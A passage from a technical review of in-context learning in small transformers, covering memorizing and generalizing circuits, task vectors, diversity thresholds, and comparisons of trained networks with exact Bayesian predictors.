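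The encoder must be nonlinear. A linear encoder would give each pair the sum of one number for its first symbol and another for its second. Each symbol comes first in exactly one forward pair and one backward pair, and second in exactly one of each, so the three forward pairs would have the same total as the three backward pairs. No choice of numbers could then make all the forward pairs positive and all the backward pairs negative. More generally, averaging a linear code leaves only the frequencies of single symbols. The circuit therefore needs an MLP before the averaging, and another after it to decode the result.

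Single-symbol memorizing is simpler. The first attention layer averages the symbols, and the two MLPs use this average and the current symbol to retrieve a stored table.

### Testing the circuits by intervention

Gibson and colleagues identified the circuits by ablation, which means disabling a part to see what it contributes. They divided the transformer into 23 connections. For each one, they replaced the vector passing along it with its average over 512 sequences and measured how much the forecast changed. They then kept the important connections, made a few adjustments and disabled all the rest together.

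For each strategy, the reduced network kept much of the full network's performance. Removing any further connection made it worse, and adding one back helped little. The memorizing circuits came from a network trained on 32 chains. In networks trained on 64 and 128 chains, the pair-memorizing circuit performed poorly on its own and improved only gradually as connections were restored, so the three-step description is incomplete for those networks.

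A second test, called patching, replaces an internal vector with the corresponding one from another input. The researchers ran the network on a sequence from one chain, saved the output of the second attention layer, and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from a different chain. The network then used the first chain's table to predict what follows the second sequence's current symbol. In the three-symbol example, inserting a vector from a context that favours the backward chain by 9 to 1 should change the most likely symbol after X from Y to Z. The results also held with 64 and 128 chains, so the task vector controls the choice of chain even where the rest of the circuit is less clear.

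The task vector also became more informative during training about which chain the sequence came from. Identifying one of D equally likely chains takes log₂ D bits, or 5 bits for 32 chains, and the estimated information in the vector rose towards this limit. The estimate treats the vectors from each chain as normally distributed. For 64 chains, the estimate fell late in training, which Gibson and colleagues attribute to the estimation method.

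Such a vector could represent the posterior over the stored chains, or it could contain the pair frequencies, from which the second MLP would compute the chain. To distinguish these possibilities, Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders to recover either the chain's identity or the pair frequencies, both from the transformer's vector and from vectors built specifically for each purpose. The decoders always recovered pair frequencies less accurately from the transformer's vector than from a vector built only to identify chains. They recovered identity more accurately from the transformer's vector than from a vector built only to store frequencies, provided D was small enough for the width of the network.

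They conclude that the vector represents the posterior. The result supports this for small D, since a decoder that identifies the chain minimizes log loss by outputting posterior probabilities. It doesn't show that the vector's probabilities are accurate for each context, which is a stricter requirement.

Large language models contain heads that resemble parts of both circuits. Function-vector heads produce a vector that summarises the task shown in a prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that these heads overlap little with induction heads and contribute more to learning from a few examples. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in three models. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy on prompts with examples more than removing induction heads did, but removing induction heads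 had the larger effect on how much longer context improves ordinary text prediction. The similarity to the small transformer is loose, because nobody knows which tasks count as stored in a language model.

### The lower threshold, at about 94 chains

When trained on fewer than about 94 chains, Gibson and colleagues' networks went straight from single-symbol generalizing to memorizing. With more chains, they formed an induction head, at a time that didn't depend on the number of chains. The researchers located the threshold by checking whether the induction head's attention pattern passed a set strength within 10,000 training steps. When they trained 64 networks with different starting weights on 94 chains, each either formed an induction head early or failed to form one within 50,000 steps.

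They explain this as a race like the one Nguyen and Reddy described for the item-labelling task, where more tasks slow memorization. Here the two developing circuits compete through their shares of the forecast:

forecast = s × generalizing circuit + (1 − s) × memorizing circuit

Training increases the share s when the generalizing circuit gives the symbol that appears a higher probability than the memorizing circuit does. The share also scales the training signal each circuit receives, so the circuit that is ahead early in training can end up dominant even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

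Two interventions in training tested the explanation:

- To slow the generalizing circuit, the researchers cut the training signal for attention to the previous symbol to a tenth, without changing how the network computed its forecasts. The threshold roughly doubled.
- To speed up memorizing, they supplied the second MLP with the identity of the true chain. The threshold rose about tenfold.

Separate checks confirmed that each intervention mainly affected the circuit it targeted. The first intervention is the cleaner test because it changes only the speed of learning. Supplying the chain's identity also removes the need to infer it from the context, so it makes memorizing an easier task as well as speeding up learning.

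### The upper threshold, at about 7,000 chains

Just above the lower threshold, generalization was transient. Gibson and colleagues measured the time from the appearance of the induction head until the training loss fell below that of the ideal pair-generalizing predictor, which is possible only with some memorization. This time increased steeply with D, roughly in proportion to

1 / (7,000 − D)²

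By this formula, the wait is about four times as long at 3,500 chains as at 100, and nearly a hundred times as long at 6,300. It becomes infinite at 7,000, so a network with more chains than that should never switch to memorizing.

A second estimate came from counting the chains that each network had memorized. A chain counted as memorized if the network's loss on it was at least 0.001 nats below that of the ideal pair-generalizing predictor. Beyond about 256 chains, networks memorized only some of them, and the fraction fell as D rose. Extending this trend in a straight line gives zero at about 5,000 chains. The two estimates are of the same order, but both are extrapolations, and a finite training run can't distinguish a network that would always generalize from one that would switch strategies very slowly.

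Gibson and colleagues suggest that the limit is how many tables the memorizing circuit can store and retrieve. To test this, they built a stripped-down version of the circuit that receives neighbouring pairs directly and averages their codes. They measured the number of chains at which it stopped outperforming the ideal pair-generalizing predictor. A deeper encoder hardly changed this number, but removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers cut it about tenfold. A longer task vector raised it steeply. So the bottleneck appears to be turning a task vector into the right table, since identifying the chain takes comparatively little capacity.

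This is good evidence that the decoder limits the stripped-down model, but weaker evidence about the full transformer. The stripped-down model trained for at most 400,000 steps, so a decoder that learns slowly could look like one that lacks capacity.

### Which explanation of the switch do the thresholds support?

The results at the lower threshold favour the race over explanations based only on the loss and complexity of the finished predictors. Weakening one part's training signal changed which strategy the network learned, even though it doesn't affect the loss or complexity of those predictors or how much the network can store. Limited capacity also can't be the reason, because networks trained on somewhat more than 94 chains eventually memorized them.

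The later return to memorizing fits several theories. The race explains only why memorizing comes second, and the trade-off between loss and complexity that Wurgaft and colleagues proposed could still describe how long the return takes.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, give a reason to doubt that capacity matters much in this range. In their training sets, three common tasks supplied 90% of the sequences and a varying number of rare tasks shared the other 10%. Adding rare tasks pushed the networks towards generalization, and increasing the width from 32 to 512, or training longer, only delayed this shift. Over the range they could test, the effect of adding rare tasks disappeared when they kept the amount of data per rare task constant.

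Yan and colleagues conclude that the amount of data per task drives the transition. This fits the race at the lower threshold, because a network that trains on more chains sees each one less often and memorizes it more slowly. But it doesn't rule out a capacity limit at several thousand chains. A direct test would be to increase D and the training time together, keeping the number of sequences per chain constant, and check whether networks trained on more than 7,000 chains still fail to memorize them.

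Park and colleagues found that a network four times as wide needed about 16 times as many chains before it generalized from pairs. They attribute this to faster memorization in the wider network, although it could look like an effect of capacity. A single change in architecture can therefore affect both storage and speed, so interventions that change only speed are more informative.

### The task-vector circuit can also generalize

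In principle, a task vector can describe a chain that the network has never seen. The context Y Z X Z X Z X contains one YZ pair, three ZX pairs and two XZ pairs. If the encoder gives each of the nine possible pairs its own coordinate, the averaged vector contains the proportions 1/6, 3/6 and 2/6. The decoder can then select the pairs that begin with X, all of which end in Z. An induction head computes the same thing, apart from the correction for small samples.

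Gibson and colleagues found that their stripped-down circuit learned to do this when the task vector had about V² numbers, or 100 for ten symbols, and the training set was diverse enough. Its loss on new chains approached that of the ideal pair-generalizing predictor, although the circuit can't form an induction head. With a wide enough residual stream, the full transformer also generalized from pairs when they forced its second attention layer to attend evenly.

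An induction head has a large advantage here because it retrieves only the information about the current symbol. The task vector must contain the whole table, since the same average is used whatever symbol comes last. The induction head is therefore more practical for a network with a narrow residual stream.

With few training chains, the stripped-down circuit memorized even when its vector was large enough to hold the whole table. We therefore can't identify a network's strategy from its wiring alone. A task vector can represent probabilities over stored chains in one network and pair frequencies in another, and a network with no induction head may still generalize.

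### Does any single part set the balance?

Some parts have an identified role in weighing prior knowledge against context, but each within only one strategy. In the memorizing circuit, the task vector selects among stored chains. In the generalizing circuit of D'Angelo and colleagues, attention to the starting marker sets the weight of a uniform prior relative to the counts. Increasing that attention would move the forecast closer to uniform, but it wouldn't make the network retrieve a stored chain.

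The second attention layer comes closest to a switch between memorizing and generalizing. In Gibson and colleagues' networks, it attends evenly when they memorize from pairs, and only to matching positions when they generalize from pairs. But these patterns are averages over many sequences, measured in different networks and at different stages of training, so they don't show that a single network changes the pattern when a prompt comes from an unfamiliar chain. The share s in the race is part of a simplified explanation of training, and no separate component of the traced circuits corresponds to it.

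Yan and colleagues provide the best evidence that one network can have both strategies available. They averaged the network's internal vectors for each of the three common tasks and took the subspace spanned by those averages. They then found a second subspace, at right angles to the first, that mattered for new tasks. The results below show the effect of removing the contents of each subspace separately. A result of 100% means that the network lost all the benefit it had gained from the context.

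| Tasks | Subspace removed | Loss of benefit, common tasks | Loss of benefit, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | Common-task | 211% | 12% |
| Dice | Second | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | Common-task | 132% | 13% |
| Markov chains | Second | 2% | almost 100% |
| Linear regression | Common-task | 84% | −1% |
| Linear regression | Second | 3% | 85% |

Removing the same number of random directions had little effect, so the damage is specific to the directions originally removed. Values above 100% mean the forecasts became worse than they would have been without the context.

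The two strategies can therefore use largely separate directions in the same residual stream, and a prompt's origin determines which directions matter for the forecast. Yan and colleagues don't explain how the network computes its forecasts for new tasks or identify a component that selects between the subspaces. There may be no such component, since the balance could emerge from how later layers combine the two subspaces if each responds only to contexts that suit it. To show that a single component sets the balance, researchers would have to change only that component and move the forecast smoothly from the memorizing predictor to the generalizing one while both circuits still work.

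## How closely do trained models match the Bayesian predictor?

A network can follow the right strategy and still give inaccurate probabilities. To measure the error, researchers run the network and an exact Bayesian predictor on the same sequences and compare their forecasts. They mostly use three measures, given here in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats):

- The gap is the network's regret minus the Bayesian predictor's regret after the same number of tokens.
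- The divergence is the KL divergence between the two forecasts.
- The entropy error is the absolute difference between the entropies of the two forecasts.

When the test tasks are drawn from the training prior, the average gap equals the average divergence, for the same reason that the Bayesian forecast has the lowest average log loss. The average gap is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if the forecasts agree.

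With other test tasks, a network can score perfectly on one measure and still be far from the Bayesian predictor. Suppose the test coin is fair, but the Bayesian predictor assumes a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8. After some context, it gives heads a probability of 80%, while the network gives heads 20%. Both forecasts have a regret of 0.32 bits and an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the gap and the entropy error are both zero, but the divergence is 1.2 bits. Researchers also average each measure over many sequences, which can hide errors on rare contexts.

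Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal made an early comparison of this kind in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* (2023). Their transformers tracked the Bayesian predictor for single families of regression functions and for mixtures of families, but departed from it on functions outside the training families. Feder and Urbanke made the comparison in *Learning Source Structure* (2026) for sequences of symbols in which one part of the context carries information about another.

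### Six sources with known answers

Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on the following sources.

| Source | How it generates a sequence |
|---|---|
| Coins | One coin, with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, or with any bias from 0 to 1 |
| Visible pairs | Each of 64 symbols stands for a pair of values from 1 to 8, and the two values follow separate Markov chains |
| Hidden pairs | The same idea with 2 × 8 = 16 symbols, but every sequence assigns symbols to pairs in a new random way |
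| Unrelated rows | A 64-symbol Markov chain whose rows of transition probabilities share only their degree of concentration |
| Shared popularity | A 64-symbol chain in which every row is a distorted copy of one popularity ranking |
| Mixture | One of the three 64-symbol sources, picked at random |

The researchers make each row by multiplying L random probability vectors entry by entry and rescaling the result. A larger L concentrates more of the row's probability on a few symbols.

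Every sequence gets new parameters, so except for the pair of coins, D is unlimited and the generalizing predictor is also the best one for the training data. Memorizing and generalizing don't conflict in these experiments, so the results show how closely a network can match Bayes' rule when training consistently favours one predictor.

For coins, the match is almost exact. Feder and Urbanke trained one small two-layer network on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and another on coins of every bias. They tested both on the same sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 predictions, the total loss of the network trained on only those two coins was 2.293 bits lower than the other's. The difference between the two exact Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits, and the 0.003-bit discrepancy is well within the sampling error of 0.015. On sequences from its own training prior, each network's average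 divergence from the exact forecast was about 0.00001 bits per prediction.

Two layers were also nearly enough for visible pairs, with a gap below 0.01 bits after 1,024 tokens. Hidden pairs were much harder because the network had to work out from each sequence which symbols belonged together.

| Predictor | Training sequences | Regret after 1,024 tokens (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 6.4 million | 0.143 and 0.134 |
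| 2 layers | 25.6 million | 0.128 and 0.120 |
| 4 layers | 25.6 million | 0.107 and 0.056 |
| 8 layers | 25.6 million | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Bayesian, ignoring the pairs | – | 0.124 |
| Bayesian | – | 0.038 |

The two-layer networks did about as well as a Bayesian predictor that treats the 16 symbols as unrelated, and four times as much training barely improved them. The eight-layer networks nearly reached the optimum, but they were also four times as wide and had almost 50 times as many parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth. Chance also affected the results, since one four-layer run ended with almost twice the regret of the other.

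The eight-layer networks' final gap was only about 0.002 bits, but their gaps were larger earlier in the sequence, at 0.025 and 0.022 bits after 256 tokens. At that stage, the correct forecast averages over many possible assignments of symbols to pairs, out of 259,459,200 in total. An ideal predictor loses 27.5 bits over the whole sequence because it doesn't know the assignment, close to the maximum of log₂ 259,459,200, or 28 bits. The eight-layer networks lost a further 9.6 and 8.5 bits.

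Networks trained on the shared-popularity source improved similarly. After 64 tokens, the largest gap was 0.22 bits with two layers and below 0.007 bits with eight.

### Four tests of the response to new conditions

A network could match the Bayesian predictor on ordinary sequences by using a rule that resembles Bayes' rule only on those sequences. Feder and Urbanke therefore calculated how a Bayesian predictor with the training prior would behave in four further tests, then measured the networks on those tests without retraining them.

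| Test | Quantity, in bits | Predicted | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled pairs | Regret after 1,024 tokens | 2.237 in the long run | 2.309 |
| Change after 256 tokens | Extra regret after 1,024 tokens when both chains change | 0.345 | 0.350 |
| First appearance of a symbol | Improvement on uniform guessing after 64 tokens | 0.799 | 0.793 |
| Order of the symbols | Benefit of using the order after 64 tokens | 0.262 | 0.263 |

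**Scrambled pairs.** A network trained on visible pairs receives sequences whose 64 labels have been randomly permuted. If it still reads each label as the pair (U, V) it stood for in training, the two values no longer follow separate chains. A Bayesian predictor with the training prior can only fit two separate chains, so its regret approaches

H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V)

where U′ and V′ are the next values and H is the remaining entropy. The first two terms are the loss from predicting each value using only its own predecessor. The third is the loss of a predictor that knows the true source. With L = 4 for both chains, this is 5.345 − 3.108 = 2.237 bits. The limit assumes an endless context. After 1,024 tokens the exact Bayesian regret was 2.299, which is the fairer comparison for the transformer's 2.309. On average (geometrically), the network gave the actual next symbol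 about a fifth of the probability that the true source gave it.

The match was much looser early on. After 32 tokens, regret exceeded the Bayesian value by 0.209 bits in the two-layer network and by about 0.062 bits in the four-layer network.

**A change in mid-sequence.** After 256 tokens, one or both of the chains behind the visible pairs switch to new transition probabilities. The Bayesian predictor assumes a constant source, so it keeps counting the old tokens as evidence. Its forecast for each pair is the product of separate forecasts for the two values, so the KL divergence for the pair is the sum of the divergences for each value. Two changes must therefore add exactly twice as much regret as one. The network's extra regret after one change was 0.1725 bits, so the predicted extra regret after two is 0.345 bits.

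Doubling alone is weak evidence, because any predictor that handles the two values separately and symmetrically would show it. The total regret is more informative. With two changes, it was 0.416 bits for the network and 0.417 bits for the Bayesian predictor.

**A symbol's first appearance.** When the current symbol is new to the sequence, the network has seen nothing follow it. Under the shared-popularity source, the other rows still help predict what comes next, and the eight-layer network used almost all of this information. A network trained on unrelated rows, where other rows can't help, stayed within about 0.0005 bits of a uniform forecast. Predicting from a simple count of past symbols would have raised its loss by 0.07 to 0.41 bits. The networks therefore used the other rows only when their training prior made those rows relevant.

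**The value of order.** Feder and Urbanke trained a second network on the same sequences with every symbol after the first shuffled. This network could learn symbol frequencies but not which symbol follows which. The difference between the two networks' losses measures how much the first network gains from order, and with L = 3 it agreed with the Bayesian calculation. With L = 0, order carries no information, so looking for patterns in it can only increase the loss. The increase was slight for both the network and the Bayesian predictor, but after 32 tokens it was 0.067 bits for the network and 0.031 for the Bayesian predictor.

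These results show that the networks learned the consequences of their prior in some detail. Feder and Urbanke suggest that attention collects the relevant counts and the MLPs turn them into predictions, but they did not look inside the networks to check.

### Following Bayes' rule and being confidently wrong

In the scrambled-pairs test, the forecasts are poor but not overconfident. In the long run, the Bayesian predictor's average entropy is 5.345 bits, which equals its average loss and is not far below the 6 bits of uniform guessing. With coins, the same fault can occur in forecasts that are nearly certain.

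Feder and Urbanke tested the network trained on the 0.2 and 0.8 coins on a coin with bias 0.4. As with the 0.55 coin earlier, the exact Bayesian forecast converges to the bias of the nearer training coin, here 20% heads. After 256 tosses, its regret is 0.151 bits per toss. The two-coin network did slightly better than exact Bayes, with a regret of 0.130, but the network trained on every bias had a regret of only 0.003.

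Errors are larger when the coin's bias changes partway through a sequence. Feder and Urbanke switched the bias from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses and scored the forecasts after 256. By then, heads and tails are about level on average, but in a single sequence one usually leads by ten or so. With a lead of ten, the two-coin predictor assigns almost all its probability to one coin, which is the wrong one about half the time. Forecasting 20% heads for a coin that lands heads 80% of the time gives a regret of 1.2 bits, so the average regret should be a little under 0.6. The exact Bayesian value is 0.569, and the network trained on the two coins had a regret of 0.598. The network trained on coins of every bias had a regret of only 0.276, because it forecast close to 50% heads.

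A small gap to the Bayesian predictor is therefore evidence that a model is calibrated, but only with respect to the training prior. It doesn't mean the model will predict well when that prior excludes the truth. The gap is also less predictable in that case, because the resulting sequences hardly ever occur in training. At one point after the switch, the two-coin network's regret was 0.17 bits lower than the exact Bayesian value.

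### Sampling the prior and posterior from a network

Comparing forecasts may also fail to identify the posterior behind them. In the two-weight regression of Aswadi and colleagues, the only observation has input (1, 1) and target 1, so the weights must sum to 1 if we ignore noise. The target for input (1, −1) is the first weight minus the second.

Under a standard Gaussian prior, the difference between the weights is independent of their sum, so observing the sum doesn't change the distribution of the difference. It still has mean 0 and variance 2. If the prior instead makes most weights zero, the likely weight pairs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which give differences of +1 and −1 with equal probability. The mean is 0 in both cases, so a network that outputs only the mean would make the same prediction under either prior.

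A predictor can give the same next-token probabilities whether it is very uncertain about the task or almost sure of it. For a coin of unknown bias, the predicted chance of heads is one half both before the first toss and after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. Long continuations distinguish the two cases. The share of heads would vary evenly between 0 and 1 across continuations that start before the first toss, but would stay within a few percentage points of one half across those that start after the 1,000 tosses.

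In predictive Monte Carlo, the sampling method that Aswadi and colleagues used to recover a network's prior over coins, the network repeatedly draws the next token from its own forecast and adds it to the context. The researchers then estimate the task from the completed sequence, using colour frequencies for urns, transition frequencies for Markov chains and a least-squares fit for regression. Each run gives one approximate sample, from the prior if the context was initially empty and from the posterior otherwise.

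The justification is a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. If reordering the tokens of an infinite sequence never changes its probability, the sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn a task at random and then generated each token independently from it. The long-run token frequencies identify the task. A related theorem covers Markov chains.

In a test with coins, Aswadi and colleagues used a context of 5 heads and 27 tails, for which the correct posterior has a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The estimates from 1,000 continuations of 450 tosses followed this posterior closely. For regression, they had to replace the usual single-number output with probabilities for 256 intervals, because the method needs a distribution to sample from.

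They then applied the method to networks trained on a few tasks:

| Setting | Prior | Posterior, stored tasks | Posterior, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urns, D = 8 | Memorizing | Memorizing | Memorizing |
| Regression, D = 8 | Memorizing | Memorizing | Neither predictor's |
| Markov chains, D = 4 | Memorizing | Memorizing | Memorizing, less clearly |

The sampled posteriors also showed the diversity threshold as D increased, and transient generalization at intermediate diversity (32 tasks for urns and regression, 8 for Markov chains). For urns with contexts of 16 balls, the posteriors changed visibly with D, but the forecasts did not. This is the best evidence that sampling adds useful information.

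The regression network's behaviour on new tasks remains unexplained. The network's posterior may differ from both reference posteriors, or the samples may not represent a posterior at all. De Finetti's theorem applies exactly to an ideal Bayesian predictor, but a trained network only approximates one, and its errors could build up as it continues its own output.

Weaker conditions than de Finetti's would also be enough. One is that the network's forecast should not drift on average as it generates tokens. The correct forecast for a coin of unknown bias meets this condition. After two heads, the forecast for another head is 75%. The next toss raises it to 80% with probability 0.75 or lowers it to 60% with probability 0.25, so the average stays at 75%. Aswadi and colleagues cite earlier work in which TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions for tables of data, fails this condition. Tests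 of whether TabPFN meets a looser condition were inconclusive because they required too many samples.

Aswadi and colleagues did not verify any of these conditions for their own networks. They argue that a close match with a known posterior is enough to validate the samples. That is reasonable, but it means the method is most trustworthy where researchers already know the posterior. If the samples don't match, researchers can't tell whether the network's beliefs or the method is at fault.

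### Choosing between classes of rules

A predictor may also have to infer which class of rules a task belongs to. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) tests this with functions on 16 symbols. A "wind tunnel" is a controlled test with an exact answer. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra used the term the same way in an earlier study, where the class was always known.

Half of the sequences use a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps round after 15. The other half use an arbitrary bijection, a random one-to-one matching of inputs and outputs. The context lists inputs with their outputs and never repeats an input.

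The first pair always fits some rotation, so it isn't evidence for either class. If the second pair fits the same rotation, it had probability 1 under the rotation class and 1/15 under the bijection class, because 15 outputs were still free. It therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the rotation class by 15, and the next pairs that fit multiply them by 14, then 13, then 12, and so on.

| Pairs that fit one rotation | Odds for the rotation class | Posterior probability |
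|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.938 |
| 3 | 210 | 0.995 |
| 4 | 2,730 | 0.9996 |
| 5 | 32,760 | 0.99997 |

One pair that doesn't fit a class reduces that class's posterior to zero. The preference for the simpler class arises without an added penalty for complexity, because the rotation class spreads its probability over only 16 functions, while the bijection class spreads its probability over about 2 × 10¹³.

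A transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned this task with an average entropy error of 0.12 bits, and one with 25 million parameters had an error of 0.008 bits. When a pair contradicted the rotation, the smaller transformer's confidence correctly dropped at once.

Dalal and colleagues also used involutions, which match the symbols up in twos. If an involution maps 3 to 9, it must map 9 to 3. Most pairs say little about whether the function is an involution, but a pair that completes a match is strong evidence. If it comes third, it multiplies the odds by 14. The network's entropy error was about 0.01 bits, whether the symbols kept their meaning or received new random labels in every sequence. (Language models without training on the task showed the same trend far less accurately.)

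The new labels made rotations impossible to learn in these experiments. The table lists the entropy errors in bits for the 2.8-million-parameter network, which had to distinguish each class from arbitrary bijections.

| Class | Same symbols throughout | New labels in every sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Involutions | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Rotations | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiplication by a constant | 0.03 | 1.17 |
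| Multiplication and addition (ax + b) | 1.11 | – |

A network only has to check whether a symbol has appeared before and what it was paired with to recognise an involution, but it has to calculate with the symbols to recognise a rotation. The relabelled sequences began with a header that gave the order of the symbols, so the correct posterior could still be calculated. The network learned to rule out outputs that had already been used but did not recognise rotations, and increasing its size to 316 million parameters barely changed the error.

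Further tests showed that the difficulty lies in combining two steps, reading the header and then adding. Arbitrary labels caused no difficulty if they stayed the same in all sequences, with an error of 0.009 bits. A network trained only to read the header did so perfectly, but another that had to do both answered correctly only 18.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. A network can therefore match Bayes' rule to within a hundredth of a bit on one problem and fail on another where the same evidence leads to the same posterior.

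The failure on ax + b shows that stable symbols are not always enough either. Models with 25 million parameters still failed, but Dalal and colleagues did not try the longer training or the gradual increase in difficulty that had helped with rotations, so the task may still be learnable.

How closely the network appears to match the Bayesian predictor also depends on the measure here. When the network had to distinguish involutions from functions that link the symbols in rings of three, its error in the class probability was only about 0.001, but its entropy error was 0.077 bits. The researchers measured the class probability only at positions where one answer settles the class, which is an easy part of the problem. The network can get that part right while the rest of its prediction is less accurate.

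Feder and Urbanke's mixture of sources also requires a choice between classes, but two of the three sources can produce many of the same Markov chains, so a correct forecaster must sometimes remain undecided however long the sequence is. After four predictions, the exact excess loss from not knowing the source was 0.176 bits, and two-layer networks had an excess loss of about 0.21 bits.

### Supplying the prior in the context

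In all these experiments, the prior comes from training and stays fixed afterwards. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, trained a transformer to take its prior from the context instead. The context starts with 20 example datasets from different tasks that share one prior, and special markers separate them from the dataset for the current task. In the regression experiments, the typical size of the regression weights changes from one context to the next, and the transformer has to infer it from the example datasets.

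The right comparison is a hierarchical Bayesian predictor, which infers the prior from the example datasets, then updates it on the current data. For linear regression, the network's forecasts were almost identical to this predictor's. A network without the example datasets did worse, especially when the current task had few observations.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the network treated all the data as evidence about a single task by keeping the current dataset fixed at five observations and changing only the example datasets. The network's forecasts were much closer to those of a Bayesian predictor with the correct prior than to those of one that pooled all the data.

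A network trained only on light-tailed priors still worked on moderately heavier tails, but it failed on priors so heavy-tailed that they have no finite variance. The hierarchical Bayesian predictor with the same assumptions failed in nearly the same cases, so the network's failures came from its assumptions about possible priors.

Zhu and colleagues also had a network predict real air temperatures, giving it two example datasets from the same region at other times. When training covered the whole year, the example datasets lowered the log loss on test data from −2.02 to −2.33 (log loss can be negative for continuous quantities). When the network trained on January to June and the test data came from July to December, the example datasets raised the log loss from −0.39 to 7.13.

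## Does the network represent its own uncertainty, and where?

A network can match the Bayesian forecast closely without representing its uncertainty in any separate, readable form. Researchers make three claims about what happens inside the network, and each needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim is that researchers can decode the uncertainty from the network's activations. They usually test this with a linear probe, a regression that predicts the correct posterior or its entropy from the activations. The probe should work on held-out contexts and fail when researchers pair contexts with the wrong posteriors. It should also predict better than simple substitutes such as the position t, which already allows a fair guess because uncertainty usually falls as the context grows.

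A quantity that can be decoded from the network's activations may have no effect on its forecast. To show that the network uses the quantity, researchers have to change the activations along the decoded direction and check that the forecast moves as Bayes' rule requires. Equally large changes in random directions should have little effect.

The most specific claim is that one component sets how much each observation counts. If so, changing that component should alter the forecast as if the prior had become stronger or weaker. Suppose there are two symbols with counts of 3 and 1, and the network adds one imaginary observation of each. It then gives the more common symbol a probability of 4/6, or 67%. If it added four of each, the probability would be 7/12, or 58%. With counts of 75 and 25, the same change moves the forecast only from 75% to 73%, because the data outweigh either prior. A component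 that scaled down the scores before the softmax would instead make every forecast less extreme. If it lowered 67% to 58%, it would lower 75% to 63%. Researchers therefore have to test a component at several context lengths to tell a change of prior from a general loss of confidence.

### The first wind-tunnel study

Agarwal and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks with exact posteriors and then looked inside them. Three of the tasks involve uncertainty.

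- **Bijection.** Each sequence uses a new arbitrary bijection, as in the study by Dalal and colleagues, but with 20 symbols and no other class of rules to consider. All unused outputs are equally likely, so the correct entropy at the k-th input is log₂(21 − k) bits.
- **Hidden Markov model.** An unseen state moves at random between five values and produces one of five symbols at each step. Every sequence has new tables for the moves and the symbols, and a header gives the network those tables. The network has to work out the state from the symbols.
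- **Regression.** The network sees six noisy examples of a linear function with three unknown weights. It then gives probabilities for 41 intervals of the next target.

In the hidden Markov task, the correct belief about the state changes with every symbol:

new belief in state s ∝ p(symbol | s) × Σ p(s | s′) × old belief in s′, summed over s′

For comparison, the researchers trained MLPs that received the whole context but had no attention.

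| Task | Measure | Transformer | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bijection | Entropy error, bits | 0.003 | 1.85 |
| Hidden Markov model | Entropy error, bits | 0.000075 | 0.41 |
| Regression | KL divergence, nats | 0.034 | 0.22 |

The match is closest in the two tasks that test a learned prior the least. In the bijection task, the network needs only a list of used outputs and can ignore the inputs. In the hidden Markov task, it does weigh an old belief against each new symbol, but it can get the necessary weighting from the header. The match is looser in regression, which requires a prior over the unknown weights.

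The hidden Markov figure also calls for caution. When Agarwal and colleagues compared different architectures on this task, their transformer had an error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times that figure. They explain that the comparison used a smaller model, but they list 2.7 million parameters for it and 2.68 million for the main one. A standard transformer with the main model's stated layers and widths would have about 7 million, so the main model may have been larger than listed. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because five training runs gave nearly identical error curves.

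Two other reported figures for this task are incompatible. The average KL divergence from the exact forecast is 0.00011 nats, and the average total variation distance (half the summed absolute differences in probability) is 0.018. Pinsker's inequality limits the distance to at most 0.0074 for that divergence. The networks clearly learned to track the hidden state, but the figures supporting the claim of near-perfect accuracy don't fully agree.

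### Heads, layers and probes

In the bijection network, disabling one first-layer head did far more damage than disabling any other head. Removing any whole layer raised the entropy error more than tenfold. Agarwal and colleagues propose that the first layer gives each hypothesis its own direction, the middle layers narrow attention to the hypotheses that remain, and the last layers refine the probabilities.

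The damage shows that later layers depend on the head's output, but not that the head sets up hypotheses. A head that only marked which tokens were outputs would be just as necessary.

The measurements of direction give little further support. In the first layer, attention compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at every earlier one. The average absolute cosine between different keys was 0.052 (zero would mean exactly perpendicular). Independent random vectors in 192 dimensions should average about √(2/(192π)), or 0.058, rather than the 0.082 the paper uses for comparison, so the learned keys are only about 10% closer to perpendicular than random vectors. In the hidden Markov network, which has 256 dimensions, the keys averaged 0.061, higher than the 0.050 expected for random vectors.

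To locate the numerical part of the update, the researchers fitted a linear probe for the correct entropy to the residual stream just before each attention or MLP block, then applied the same probe just after it. The error fell most across the MLPs, and they conclude that attention mainly moves information while the MLPs do most of the calculation. The caption to these results contradicts itself about whether a positive change means improvement. The method would also miss any information about uncertainty that a block adds in a new direction, because the probe is fitted before the block. Fitting a separate probe after each block would avoid this.

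Late in training, the attention outputs in the bijection network also spread out along a smooth curve, ordered by the correct entropy. Over the same period, forecasts near the end of the sequence became more accurate, while the attention patterns hardly changed. The curve could represent either confidence or position, because position determines the correct entropy in this task as long as no input repeats. Some test sequences did repeat inputs, which makes the correct entropy drop to zero, so comparing repeated and new inputs at the same position would distinguish the two explanations.

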